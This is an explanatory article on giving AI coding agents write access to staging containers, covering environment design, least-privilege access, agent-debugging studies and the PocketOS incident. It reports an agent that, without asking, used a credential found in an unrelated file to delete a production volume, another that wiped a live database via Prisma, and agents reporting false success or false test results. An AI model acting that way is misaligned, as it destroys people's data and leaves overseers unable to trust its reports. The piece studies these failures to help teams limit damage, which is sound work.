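# Giving AI agents write access to staging containers: debugging, validation and limiting the damage of mistakes

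## Staging environments, containers and what an agent does in them

A staging environment is a running copy of a software system, configured much like the original, on which a team tests changes before releasing them. The original, which real users and data depend on, is called production. Real Python's *staging environment* places staging third in a sequence of four (development, test, staging, production), and the same built software moves through all four. TechTarget's *staging environment* describes a nearly exact replica of production, down to the hardware, databases and caches, though actual copies can fall short of that. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, Pinto (2026) followed an AI agent through eight database incidents at a large technology company whose sandbox, a test copy of the system, ran an older version than production did.

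An agent, in this setting, is a language model run in a loop. It issues a command, reads the result and decides on the next command. The agent in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), for example, tries to get researchers' published code to run. It issues shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and reads their output. When it works out from an error that a library is missing or has the wrong version, it issues another command to fix that. The loop ends when the code runs or when the agent reports that it can do nothing more.

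How much such an agent can do depends heavily on whether it has write access, meaning permission to change files, processes, database rows, configuration or infrastructure. With write access to staging, an agent can reproduce a fault, change the running system and test its fix without waiting for a person. But a mistaken command can also destroy data or disrupt colleagues' work, and if a production credential has been left within the agent's reach, the mistake can affect production too.

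### Containers, images and the management API

Software in both environments commonly runs in containers. A container is a group of processes (running programs) with its own view of files, network and users. It shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls programs' access to hardware. A virtual machine has a whole operating system with its own kernel, which Docker's *What is a container?* calls a lot of overhead for isolating a single application.

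Docker's *Build and share a containerized application* describes an image as a ready-to-run package of an application and everything it needs, and a container as a running instance of that image. A course text from the University of Illinois explains that a new container matches its image exactly but diverges from it as its programs run. According to Docker's *Storage*, files that those programs write go by default into a thin writable layer on top of the image's read-only layers, and destroying the container deletes them. Data worth keeping, especially a database's files, belongs in a volume, which is storage that outlives the container. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes the practice that goes with this design, in which operators destroy a running container and start another from an updated image instead of altering it.

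The containers run on a hosting platform, which has a management API for creating, changing and deleting servers, volumes and databases. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls this side of a service the "control plane" and the part that does the service's daily work the "data plane". AWS's *Control planes and data planes* classifies launching a new server as a control-plane action, and reading from and writing to an existing disk as data-plane work. Two different credentials can therefore let an agent destroy the same data. It can delete rows with the database password, and a management API token may let it delete the server or volume that holds the database without logging in to the database.

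### One debugging run

An online shop, for example, might run its orders service in several containers. A web container serves the checkout page. When a customer presses "pay", the web container asks a payment provider to charge the card, adds a row to the orders table in the database, and puts a message on a queue, which holds jobs waiting to be done. A second container, the worker, takes messages off the queue and sends confirmation emails. The database and the queue each run in their own container and store their data on volumes. The payment provider is another company's system, which the shop reaches over the internet.

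A developer runs a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, in staging. The migration adds a required "currency" column to the orders table. Every checkout in staging now fails, and the developer asks an agent to find out why.

1. The agent reads the web container's logs and finds the error: the new order row has no value for "currency", so the insert fails. This needs read access only.

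2. It reproduces the fault by running a test script that places an order. Reproduction sounds like observation, yet it needs write access. The script makes the web container request a charge from the payment provider before the insert fails, so each attempt leaves a charge in the provider's records with no order to match it.

3. It edits a file in the running web container so that the code fills in the currency. This needs write access to the container's files, and the edit sits in the writable layer.

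4. It restarts the web program, which still has the old code in memory. This needs write access to processes, and it interrupts anyone else who is using the staging checkout. The manner of the restart matters too. Restarting the program inside the container keeps the edited file, whereas a fresh container starts from the image without it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, restarts a crashed container in a clean state, and files modified during its lifetime are lost.

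5. It queries the database to see whether the migration also filled in the currency of older orders. Of 50,000 rows (an invented figure), none has a gap. Read access is enough for the query, though an agent that borrows the web container's database password gets permission to write along with it.

6. It reruns the test. This needs write access again, and more of it takes effect than before: the row goes in, a message reaches the queue and the worker sends an email.

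7. It commits the change, which means recording it in the code repository. This needs write access to the repository and none to staging. The team then builds a new image from the committed code, and that image carries the fix onward. The edit in the third step was only a trial.

An agent with read-only access could have completed the first and fifth steps and offered a plausible diagnosis, but it could not have found out whether its fix worked. The hosting company Upsun calls an agent that can only read code "a fancy linter" (a linter is a program that flags suspicious lines). Upsun has a commercial interest in making this point because it sells copies of whole environments, but the logic holds regardless.

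Without the right tools, an agent can also need write access just to inspect a system. Pinto's agent had no live view of which database transactions were holding locks, which are temporary claims on rows that make other transactions wait. To get one, it had to write a small probe and have it released to production through a full deployment.

Real runs are longer and less tidy than the invented one. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into three multi-container applications under continuous traffic and gave agents an hour to repair each one. An attempt took 68 steps on average, and the best configuration succeeded in 64.3% of attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if service recovered under fresh traffic, the repair survived a restart or a second firing of the fault's trigger, and the agent left protected data intact and stayed within its permitted scope.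 *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) was harder, with about sixty overlapping faults per run, and the best of ten methods scored 41.3 points out of 100. Its agents often located the faults but almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active. Both papers used deliberately difficult incidents, so their results are little guide to how often an agent would fix a missing column.

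Teams that use such agents plan for long loops and false reports of success. The repair agent in *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) works on Google's code. It can read, edit and delete files, build the software and run tests, but it is limited to 100 tool calls. Before a developer sees the fix, the system checks that the agent ran the tests in its last cycle and runs them itself if not, because language models sometimes produce false test results.

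### How write access to staging differs from write access to production

The commands in the orders example would be much the same in production. Their consequences would differ on five counts.

The first difference between staging and production is who a mistake affects. A broken checkout in staging holds up the developers and testers who share the copy, but the harm stays inside the company. In production, it turns away customers. In one of Pinto's incidents, a process tried to update a queue row that another process had already deleted, and the entire sending pass aborted before any message went out, in a system whose customer base had grown to about 587,000 people.

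Staging data may be invented, scrubbed or copied straight from production. A straight copy poses nearly the same privacy risks as production because its rows describe real customers. Upsun acknowledges that this applies to its own product's clones of production, and that an agent that writes customers' rows to a log or passes them to a model provider has moved personal data somewhere new. The payment-card industry's security standard, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.5*, bars live card numbers from pre-production environments unless those environments get the full protection that cardholder data requires.

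Actions in staging should have no harmful effects outside it. The orders service in staging should hold a test key for the payment provider, so that a charge moves no money, and should send its emails to a dummy mailbox. In production, these effects are real and sometimes can't be undone. Pinto describes a fault in which the system saved queue rows too early, which put customers at risk of receiving the same message twice, and a text message can't be recalled once it is sent. Staging is harmless only if it is configured correctly. Copying the shop's containers does not copy the payment provider, and if a live key is left in the staging settings, the agent's test orders will charge real money.

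Staging is also much quicker to rebuild than production. Fu and colleagues started a new cluster from fixed images for every attempt, and a team can do the same whenever nobody needs the current contents. Upsun likewise argues that a team can quickly delete a damaged environment and clone another, but gives no timings. Production keeps changing during a repair. If the shop restores last night's copy of its orders table, it loses every order placed since then, unless it has another record of them.

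The last difference is who must approve a change. In staging, a team can let an agent act first and review afterwards. At Pinto's company, the agent had a developer's full access in the development environment, but a second developer had to approve each change before it was merged, and the pipeline to production then took about twelve minutes. When the agent needed data from the production database, it wrote the query and a person ran it. The card standard, as given in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4*, asks for roles to be divided so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". These checks take time. In all five incidents that depended on many processes running at once, the agent's first explanation was wrong, and a wrong fix could mean another trip through the pipeline. That is a small sample from one team, and Pinto both directed the agent and was the sole judge of its errors,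 but it shows why developers want a place where an agent's wrong fixes waste little time.

### "Staging" is a label

All five differences assume that an action in staging affects only staging. A server called "staging-db" is separate from production only if its credentials, network and storage are separate. For the orders service, that means the staging password must fail against the production database, no network route may lead from the staging containers to production, and the two databases must not share a volume or a backup location.

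Security standards called for separate test and production environments long before AI agents existed. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments*, which applies to that US state's agencies, requires different passwords for the two environments and either prohibits developers' access to production or limits it to troubleshooting, with all activity recorded. The federal control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Separate Test Environments* accepts physical or logical separation, provided that test activity does not affect operations and operational information does not leak into the test environment. The payment card standard's rule, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.3*, requires access controls to enforce the separation and directs assessors to examine the network configuration as well as the written policy.

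The separation between staging and production can fail without anyone noticing. Upsun describes a team that sets up a staging instance of every service its agent touches except one. The agent then works against that service's production instance, with no warning because everything still works. A tool can also be set to the wrong environment. Pinto's agent began investigating one production incident in the sandbox because its command-line tool had to be switched by hand between environments. That mistake only wasted time, but the opposite one can destroy a company's data. In April 2026, an agent with a routine staging task deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026).

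An agent's blast radius is everything that one mistaken action could damage, given the credentials and network routes the agent can reach. If the staging orders service holds only staging passwords, the blast radius is limited to the staging copy. Adding a management API token that is valid for the whole company account extends the blast radius to production, even though the agent's task and the environment's name stay the same.

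Inside that radius, the usual remedy is to save the state beforehand. A snapshot saves the state of a disk, process, machine or database at one moment, and a rollback restores it. The code repository already lets the shop return to an earlier version of its checkout code. Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing* points out that a snapshot of the whole environment also captures what version control does not track, such as installed packages and runtime configuration. Neither version control nor a snapshot can undo effects outside the system. If the worker has already emailed a customer about an order, rolling back the orders table removes the order but does not recall the email.

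## Choosing the environment and the level of write access

Before an agent starts on the orders service, the team has to decide where it will work. The most restricted option is a code-only sandbox, which holds a copy of the repository and the tools to run its tests, but no database, queue or other live service. In shared staging, the agent works in the same environment as the rest of the team. Between these two, the team can run the agent's changed copy of one service separately and connect it to the shared staging database, queue and other services. The fourth option is a per-task environment, a complete copy of staging that the team creates for one task and deletes afterwards.

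| Arrangement | What the agent can find out | What it can break | Whom it disturbs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-only sandbox | Whether the code builds and passes tests that need no live service | Its own copy of the code | Nobody | One small machine per task, plus a person's time to test the rest |
| Shared staging | Whether checkout works from payment to email | The services, database and queue that everyone uses | Everyone on staging | No extra machines, but time lost to waiting and breakages |
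| Local service connected to shared staging | Whether the changed service works with the real database and queue | Shared rows, tables and messages | Anyone who relies on the data it changes | One extra process or container per task, plus routing software |
| Per-task environment | Whether checkout works, if the copy is faithful | Its own copy | Nobody, unless copies share an outside account | A full set of containers per task, plus upkeep of the scripts that build them |

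Much of the published argument about this choice comes from companies that sell environments. MetalBear and Signadot sell ways to connect a changed service to a shared cluster, while Qovery and Shipyard sell per-task environments. These companies explain clearly how their products work, but their figures for time and money saved are their own or their customers'.

### What a sandbox without services misses

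In a code-only sandbox, an agent could read the migration script for the orders table, see that "currency" is now a required column, and write the right fix. But with no database running, its tests would rely on a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. A mock written before the migration would accept an order with no currency, so the checkout test would pass with or without the fix.

Every service that a checkout depends on adds another mock that can be out of date. In Online Boutique, a demonstration shop from Google, a checkout makes a chain of eight service calls. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), which used that shop to test simulated services, fixed mocks fail in unforeseen scenarios, and integration tests, which run services together, are most useful in those same scenarios.

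Sharma (2026), in *What Happens After AI Writes the Code*, calls the resulting faults "assumption bugs", or code that would be correct if the environment were as the agent assumed. Examples include a queue message without the expected field, a setting with a different name and a recently renamed database column. Sharma, who writes for MetalBear, also claims that agents are more prone to such bugs than people, but offers no data.

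A sandbox is cheap to run, but it may leave developers with more testing to do by hand. In *Coding Agents Write the Code. Who Verifies It Works?*, Philogene (2026), who runs Qovery, describes asking an agent to add a filter to a web service. After ten minutes, the agent returned a pull request (a proposed code change, ready for review) that had passed its sandbox tests. Philogene then spent an hour setting up a database, starting the application and trying the feature by hand, and found that the filter broke on empty arrays. A better unit test could have caught this without a database, so the anecdote is as much evidence of inadequate tests as of a limited environment.

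### One staging environment for everyone

In shared staging, the agent doesn't have to guess, because the orders table has its new column and the queue carries real messages. The team also has only one copy to maintain, which matters because copies drift out of date, as Pinto's sandbox did. A team with one agent, or a few that take turns, has little reason to build anything else.

Taking turns stops working, however, when there are too many tasks to fit in a day. Suppose the shop gives its agents 40 tasks a day and each takes 45 minutes (both figures are invented). One after another, the tasks would take 30 hours, so several agents must use staging at once.

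Agents that share a staging environment can spoil each other's results even if each does its own job correctly. Say one agent is repairing the missing currency while another, which is testing an older release, reverses the migration. The first agent reruns its checkout test, which passes because the column that caused the failure is gone. It then reports that its repair worked, although the test didn't check the repair. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) calls this kind of fault "shared environment contamination" and lists it among the problems of parallel coding agents.

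*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collision on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty release had left three services running a bad image, and one agent had to find and repair them. Another agent had to prepare a canary for one of those services, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of users' requests. The repair agent listed the cluster's services before the canary existed. The canary agent then read the name of the bad image and built the canary from it, and about two seconds later the repair agent fixed the three services on its list. The repair agent's final check showed the canary, but it judged this to be outside its task. Both agents reported success and left behind a canary that would fail only once it received traffic. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up on the good image.

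Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks designed to collide and ran each pair ten times. Without coordination, the agents left a correct final state in only 13% of trials. Everyday staging tasks would collide far less often, so this figure measures how badly agents handle a collision once it happens.

Locks, the usual remedy in databases, made the agents' results far more reliable in these trials, but the pairs ran only 1.04 times as fast as they did one after the other. Agents read widely when they start and then hold their locks through long periods of inference, so they block each other. The researchers' software instead notifies an agent when another has changed something it read, and the agent decides which of its actions to revise. With this software, the pairs came within 5% of the correctness of taking turns and ran 1.4 times as fast. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) likewise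 proposes that the program assigning tasks track what each agent reads and writes. It gives a lock before a deployment as an example of the isolation that agents need. A staging team could adopt that lock without new research software.

Signadot's *The Staging Trap* describes a more severe form of contention, in which a single faulty commit can bring down the cluster for every developer. The teams it describes merge changes all day and test them together on staging overnight, so when the run fails, developers have to work out which of the day's changes caused it. Signadot expects agents to make this unmanageable, with a team of about fifty engineers producing more than 500 pull requests a day. That looks high, given that Stripe, a far larger company described below, merges about 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since Stripe's covers only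 merged agent work and Signadot's covers every pull request, but a team should measure its own volume before it commits to a solution.

### A changed service on a shared base

Teams can reduce the contention by keeping the shared staging environment and duplicating only the service that is changing. With MetalBear's tool, mirrord, the agent runs the web program of the orders service on a developer's machine. The program receives requests from the staging cluster and uses the cluster's database and queue as though it were running there. According to Sharma, the agent can then try each change without a container build of 10 to 15 minutes or a wait for access to staging.

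Signadot does much the same inside the cluster. It starts one extra container with the changed code and adds an identifier to the header of each test request. Requests with that identifier go to the changed container, and all others go to the normal one, so several agents can test different versions of the checkout page at once. This only works if each container passes the identifier on. If the web container puts a message on the queue without it, the ordinary worker may pick up the message, and an agent trying to test a changed worker will have tested the old one.

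Both designs separate code more thoroughly than they separate data. An agent that edits the checkout page affects only its own copy of the page. But if it adds a required column to the shared orders table, every other copy of the web program starts to fail, as in the orders example. Sharma acknowledges the danger and says that mirrord handles it with filtered traffic, separate queues, policies on what users may touch, and database branches, which give each user a separately writable copy of the data. The arrangement is safe for agents only with these protections, so a team has to switch them on and test them. Without them, a connected local service is suitable for changes to application code but a poor place to try a migration.

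The cost is low because the expensive parts stay shared. In material promoting its own product, Signadot reports that its customer Brex, a financial company, cut the infrastructure cost of each preview by 99% after it stopped creating a separate set of services for every change.

### A copy for every task

If each task has its own environment, the agent doesn't share it with other users. In the sequence Philogene describes, a developer assigns an issue to Qovery's software, which creates an environment on the customer's own cluster and starts a coding agent inside it. The agent changes the code, deploys the application and runs the tests. The reviewer receives a link to a working copy of the feature, and the environment deletes itself after a set period.

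The benefit is greatest when each fault hides the next. Shipyard's *Empower coding agents to self-validate with ephemeral environments* describes a hypothetical agent that adds a download button to a web page. The button displays correctly in a local test, and an agent with only the page's code would stop there. In the full application, clicking the button produces an error because the server has no matching endpoint (an address that accepts requests). The agent adds the endpoint and clicks again, which reveals that the database lacks the necessary columns. It adds a migration to create them, and the download works.

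For the orders service, the copy must include some data as well as the containers. With an empty database, the agent could check that the repaired checkout accepts new orders, but not whether the migration filled in the currency of old ones. The copies may also still share services outside the cluster. If they all use one test account at the payment provider, one agent's charges will appear in another agent's records.

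The machines themselves can be cheap. If a copy of the shop's staging environment costs 0.40 dollars an hour (again an invented figure), the bill for the 40 daily tasks is:

40 tasks × 0.75 hours × 0.40 dollars = 12 dollars a day

A single shared copy at the same rate, left running around the clock, would cost 9.60 dollars. The two totals are close because per-task environments cost nothing between tasks, provided they are deleted promptly. If each one stays up for another two hours so that a reviewer can look at it, their total cost rises to 44 dollars. A company with hundreds of services could pay many times this rate for each copy.

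Labor is likely to matter more than either figure. At a hypothetical wage of 60 dollars an hour, one hour of manual checking costs as much as five days of these environments. But the environments also require labor, because someone has to keep the build scripts up to date. A per-task copy made from an old script will mislead the agent in the same way as an old mock.

### Stripe's devboxes

*Minions*, a two-part article by Alistair Gray, an engineer at the payments company Stripe, is one of the fuller accounts of such a system in use. It describes coding agents that typically start from a chat message and finish with a pull request, with no human step in between. Each agent works on a "devbox", a cloud server that holds Stripe's source code and runs the services under development. Stripe's engineers used devboxes long before the company had agents, often a separate one for each task.

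Stripe aims to have a devbox ready within 10 seconds, so it prepares a pool of machines in advance, with the large code repositories copied, the caches filled and the background services started. These machines cost money while they wait. In the invented shop, keeping five idle environments ready through a ten-hour working day would add 20 dollars, which is more than the tasks themselves cost.

The devboxes run in Stripe's QA (testing) environment, where agents can't reach real user data, production services or arbitrary internet addresses. Stripe reasons that any mistake on the machine will damage only one replaceable devbox, so it gives agents full permissions there and doesn't make them ask for confirmation. That reasoning doesn't cover the tools agents can call on a central server, which offers nearly 500 for internal systems and outside software. Stripe gives agents a small selection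 of these by default and has a separate control system to stop them from using the tools destructively.

Stripe limits testing as well. When an agent pushes a change, a local program first runs selected style checks in under five seconds. The change then goes to continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically tests every pushed change. CI selects the relevant tests from more than three million and applies ready-made fixes where it has them. Other failures go back to the agent, which gets one more attempt. The agent stops after a second round of CI, and a person examines any remaining failures. Stripe limits the rounds because each one adds to computing time and model usage, and further rounds bring diminishing returns.

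Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week from this process, up from about 1,000 when the first part of the article appeared. Agents write all the code in them, and people review every pull request. These are Stripe's own figures, and Stripe doesn't say how many runs it starts, how many it abandons or how long the reviews take. The count is good evidence that a large company finds the process usable, but it isn't enough to calculate a success rate.

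### Experiments on running code and debuggers

Companies that sell environments assume that an agent fixes more bugs when it can watch the software run. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, mostly on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from public Python projects. The agent receives a bug report and the code, and its fix counts if it passes the benchmark's tests.

The Microsoft Research paper *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) tested how much agents benefit from a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at a chosen line so that the user can inspect the values in memory. It compared otherwise similar agents that never had Python's standard debugger, had it from the start, or received it only after five attempted edits. All of them could read files, edit code and run the tests, within a limit of 50 steps and ten edits. The researchers ran each setup three times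 on SWE-bench-Lite, a set of 300 bugs, with the following average success rates.

| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% |

The stronger models gained a lot with a debugger, but the group without one had unusually poor tools. Its agents had no general shell, so an agent had to use one of its ten edits to print a variable's value. On short programming exercises, where little is hidden, the debugger made no clear difference. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

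A more recent paper, *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026), gave the agents a fairer alternative to the debugger. It compared agents that had only a debugger with agents that had only a shell, on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. With the model Nemotron-3-Ultra, the shell agents fixed 56.7% of the bugs and the debugger agents 49.6%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 56.7% and 40.3%. Adding a debugger to the shell didn't help either. Most of the apparent difference in which bugs the agents fixed with each tool in a single run was chance, since two attempts with a shell fixed more bugs than one with a shell and one with a debugger.

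Debuggers helped in other studies. In *InspectCoder* (2025), a repair system fixed 67.87% of faulty programs with its debugger tool and 58.86% without it. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) reports that an inspection interface designed for agents improved two existing repair systems. The benefit appears to depend a good deal on the tool's design and the model's skill with it, so a staging team can reasonably start with a shell.

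A more basic comparison is between agents that can run the project's code and agents that can't. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 200 SWE-bench bugs, with limits on execution ranging from none allowed to unlimited, over 3,000 repair attempts. The two commercial agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Codex (running GPT-5.2), fixed an average of 1.25 percentage points more bugs with execution than without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude Code fixed 63% of one set of 100 bugs without execution and 64% with it, and went from 64% to 67% on the other set. Codex went from 74% to 73% on the first set and from 73% to 75% on the second. Without execution, Claude Code also used 56 to 62% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and took about half the time.

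The restriction was slightly imperfect. The researchers enforced it mainly through instructions and by leaving out the project's dependencies, and Claude Code still tried to run tests in some tasks. When they blocked the test commands outright on the second set, the agent fixed 63% of the bugs, compared with 67% with free execution. In most comparisons, the samples were also too small to rule out a modest benefit from execution.

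Lin and colleagues found that for 81 to 100% of the bugs that the commercial agents failed to fix both with and without execution, at least one of the agent's own tests had passed along the way. This matters for staging because running the code had made wrong repairs look correct, a problem covered in the later discussion of checking a fix.

These results are a good argument against building a full environment for every small bug, but they don't settle the case of the orders service. SWE-bench bugs lie within a single repository and come with a written description, whereas the checkout failed because the code and a live database didn't match. Magnuson and colleagues themselves warn that the benchmark may contain too few failures that depend on a program's accumulated state. *ABC-Bench* (2026) comes closer to staging work. Its 224 tasks require agents to produce a web service that starts up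 and answers requests from outside, and code that merely looks right earns no credit. It measures whether agents can deliver a working service, not how much a live copy helps them do so. For now, the main argument for live services is that a test that includes only one service can miss a failure that lies between two.

### A ladder of write access

The choice of environment limits whom a mistake can hurt. The team must also decide what the agent may change within that environment, and the sensible rule is to give it the least access it needs to finish the task.

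With **read-only** access, the agent can read code, logs, settings and database rows. This is enough to explain an error, review a migration or count the orders that lack a currency, and it is a good default on shared staging. It can also be enough to find a file that needs changing. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the commercial agents edited at least one correct file in over 95% of the bugs they solved both with and without execution, and being able to run code made almost no difference to that rate. The team should create a read-only database account and keep passwords out of the settings that the agent can see.

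With **write access inside one container**, the agent can edit files, add logging, restart the program and attach a debugger. A bug in the checkout code justifies this level only if the container is the agent's own copy, because a restart on shared staging interrupts other people. A shell gives the agent access to everything in the container, including things the team has forgotten. In an early run by Magnuson and colleagues, an agent with a shell searched the repository's history, found the official fix and applied it. An agent in the web container could find the database password by searching too, so the container should hold either a password for a disposable database or no database password.

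**Write access to the test database.** Some tasks, such as reproducing the checkout failure or correcting old orders, require changing data. Most debugging only requires changing rows, and databases can grant that permission without also allowing changes to table structure. Testing a migration requires both kinds of change, which is a strong reason to do it in a per-task environment or on a database branch. On a shared database, even a correct migration can break the programs of colleagues who haven't updated their code.

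**Change infrastructure.** At this level, the agent can alter network settings, replace images, change permissions, and create or delete servers. This is the right level when the fault is in the platform itself, for instance when the worker can't reach the queue because someone configured the wrong port. The need for per-task environments doesn't justify this access, because the platform can create them. In Philogene's sequence, it does so before the coding agent starts, so the agent doesn't need a management API token. Stripe similarly uses ordinary code, without a language model, for predictable steps such as pushing a change.

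When an agent needs to change infrastructure, the team can give it specific commands instead of an open shell. Lyu and colleagues tried this on 71 tasks in Kubernetes clusters. A separate agent with read-only access built 25 tools as the work went on, and each of the 12 that could make changes came with a way to undo them. Agents limited to these tools completed 63 tasks, while agents with an ordinary shell completed 45. The researchers attribute much of the gain to the guidance that the tools provided, since an agent that sees a tool for listing ports has a hint that ports are worth checking. A team repairing the shop's queue could start with commands to view and change that queue's settings in one environment.

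## Tracing what a mistaken action can reach

A team that grants an agent modest write access can still leave far more within its reach, because an agent can use any credential it finds. This happened at PocketOS, the car-rental software company whose agent deleted a production database during a staging task. PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, have both published accounts of the deletion. The companies disagree in places, but together their accounts show how an action that began in staging reached production.

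### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the following sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

1. During a routine task in staging, the agent ran into a credential mismatch.

2. Without asking anyone, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway.

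3. For this it needed an API token, a string of characters that proves to a service that the sender may make a request. The agent searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove web domains.

4. The agent sent one request to Railway's management API. The request contained the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier, but nothing that named an environment. The API carried it out without asking for confirmation.

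5. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

Neither company explains how the agent got that identifier. The agent may have picked the wrong volume, or one that staging and production shared.

The most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up recently were missing from the restored database, but the payment provider was still billing them. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

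### Railway's account

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the request and adds that the token was on the user's own machine. The agent sent a valid request from that machine to a public address, and Railway's API treated it like any other authenticated request, so the agent didn't have to get past any barrier between the staging and production servers.

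Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years, but according to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens already existed. An account token covers everything the customer has, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be limited to a single environment. PocketOS's token was an account token, and Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane wanted a token that could only change domains, though, and a project token wouldn't have been that narrow. Of the access types Abdelwahab lists, only the one for outside applications offers a choice of individual permissions.

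Railway also used a soft delete when a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, which meant it waited 48 hours before destroying the volume and the customer could change their mind in that time. If the request came through the API, Railway deleted the volume at once.

*Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) is a report from another Railway customer who found this out on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. Two volumes were attached at the same place in a database service, which stopped the database from starting. The customer deleted one through the API to clear the conflict, but it was the one with the production data. When the customer asked for any restore point, Railway's support replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so this may well have been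 a human mistake.

Railway did recover PocketOS's data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failures and natural disasters, whether or not customers have set up their own backups. The support reply to antjanlaban didn't mention these backups. It's unclear why one customer got the data back and the other was told that the deletion was permanent, so a team can't count on a recovery that its provider hasn't promised.

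After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions, and its *Undoable deletes* (2026) announced the change on May 1. Railway also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups. An August 2026 copy of its documentation, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, still warned that the deletion call "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". A team can check which behavior applies by creating an empty volume, deleting it through the API and trying to get it back.

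### Where the reports conflict

The better date for the deletion is Friday, April 24, which comes from Crane's own post and also appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, describes the following Monday as two days after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday.

Farrant also reports an outage of more than 30 hours, but the service was probably down for less time than that. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time since the deletion, during which Railway had been unable to say whether it could recover the data. By then Crane had already restored the old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. He announced full recovery on April 27, about three days after the deletion.

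The disagreement about backups matters more to other teams. Crane wrote that the backups were destroyed because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, quoting its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab wrote that the API call also deleted the backup entries, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. It's unclear from this whether the customer's own backups survived or Railway relied entirely on its offsite copies. Either way, PocketOS couldn't use those backups when it needed them.

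Reports also differ on how much data was recovered. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a software-generated summary, lists "significant data loss", which matches Crane's position on the Saturday. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) calls the recovery "apparently" full. Full recovery seems likely, though the main evidence is Railway's own account.

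### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane and much of the press presented this reply as a confession.

The agent's explanation isn't evidence of what caused the action. A language model explains itself by generating text that fits the conversation so far, which here included safety rules, a destroyed database and a founder's demand for an explanation. Usually the model's only record of its earlier choice is the transcript, which a person could read just as well. Live Science makes a similar point and adds that agents can produce text to appease the user. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis and so isn't wholly reliable.

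The explanation could still be correct, but the agent might have sent the same request if it had never distinguished staging from production, which is closer to Abdelwahab's view of how agents behave. The request is much firmer evidence, since both companies quote it and agree on which token it carried. Crane also confirms that the rules in the reply match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. So the agent had been given written rules against destructive commands, and they didn't prevent this one.

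### A production database in the wrong setting

PocketOS's agent had to find its own credential for production. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a case from July 2026 in which a developer supplied the credential, giving Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, access to the live database of a personal project on Supabase, a database hosting service.

The most detailed account, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), is in Russian. The developer let the agent explore the code, run commands and fix problems in the database's structure. The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command in Prisma, a tool that manages migrations. The command, whose name suggests a harmless comparison, can use a "shadow database", a disposable database in which Prisma replays a project's old migrations to work out what the real one should look like. The agent entered the production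 database's address in the setting for the shadow database.

Prisma then worked as designed. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for Prisma's maker, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without a prompt. Prisma normally creates this database itself, but hosting services often don't allow that, so the developer has to supply an address by hand. The documentation warns against using the same address for both databases, but the tool didn't enforce this.

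The command reset all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews. Prisma began to rebuild them from an out-of-date folder of migrations. The folder didn't cover the tables for blog posts and API keys, so those two disappeared altogether. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

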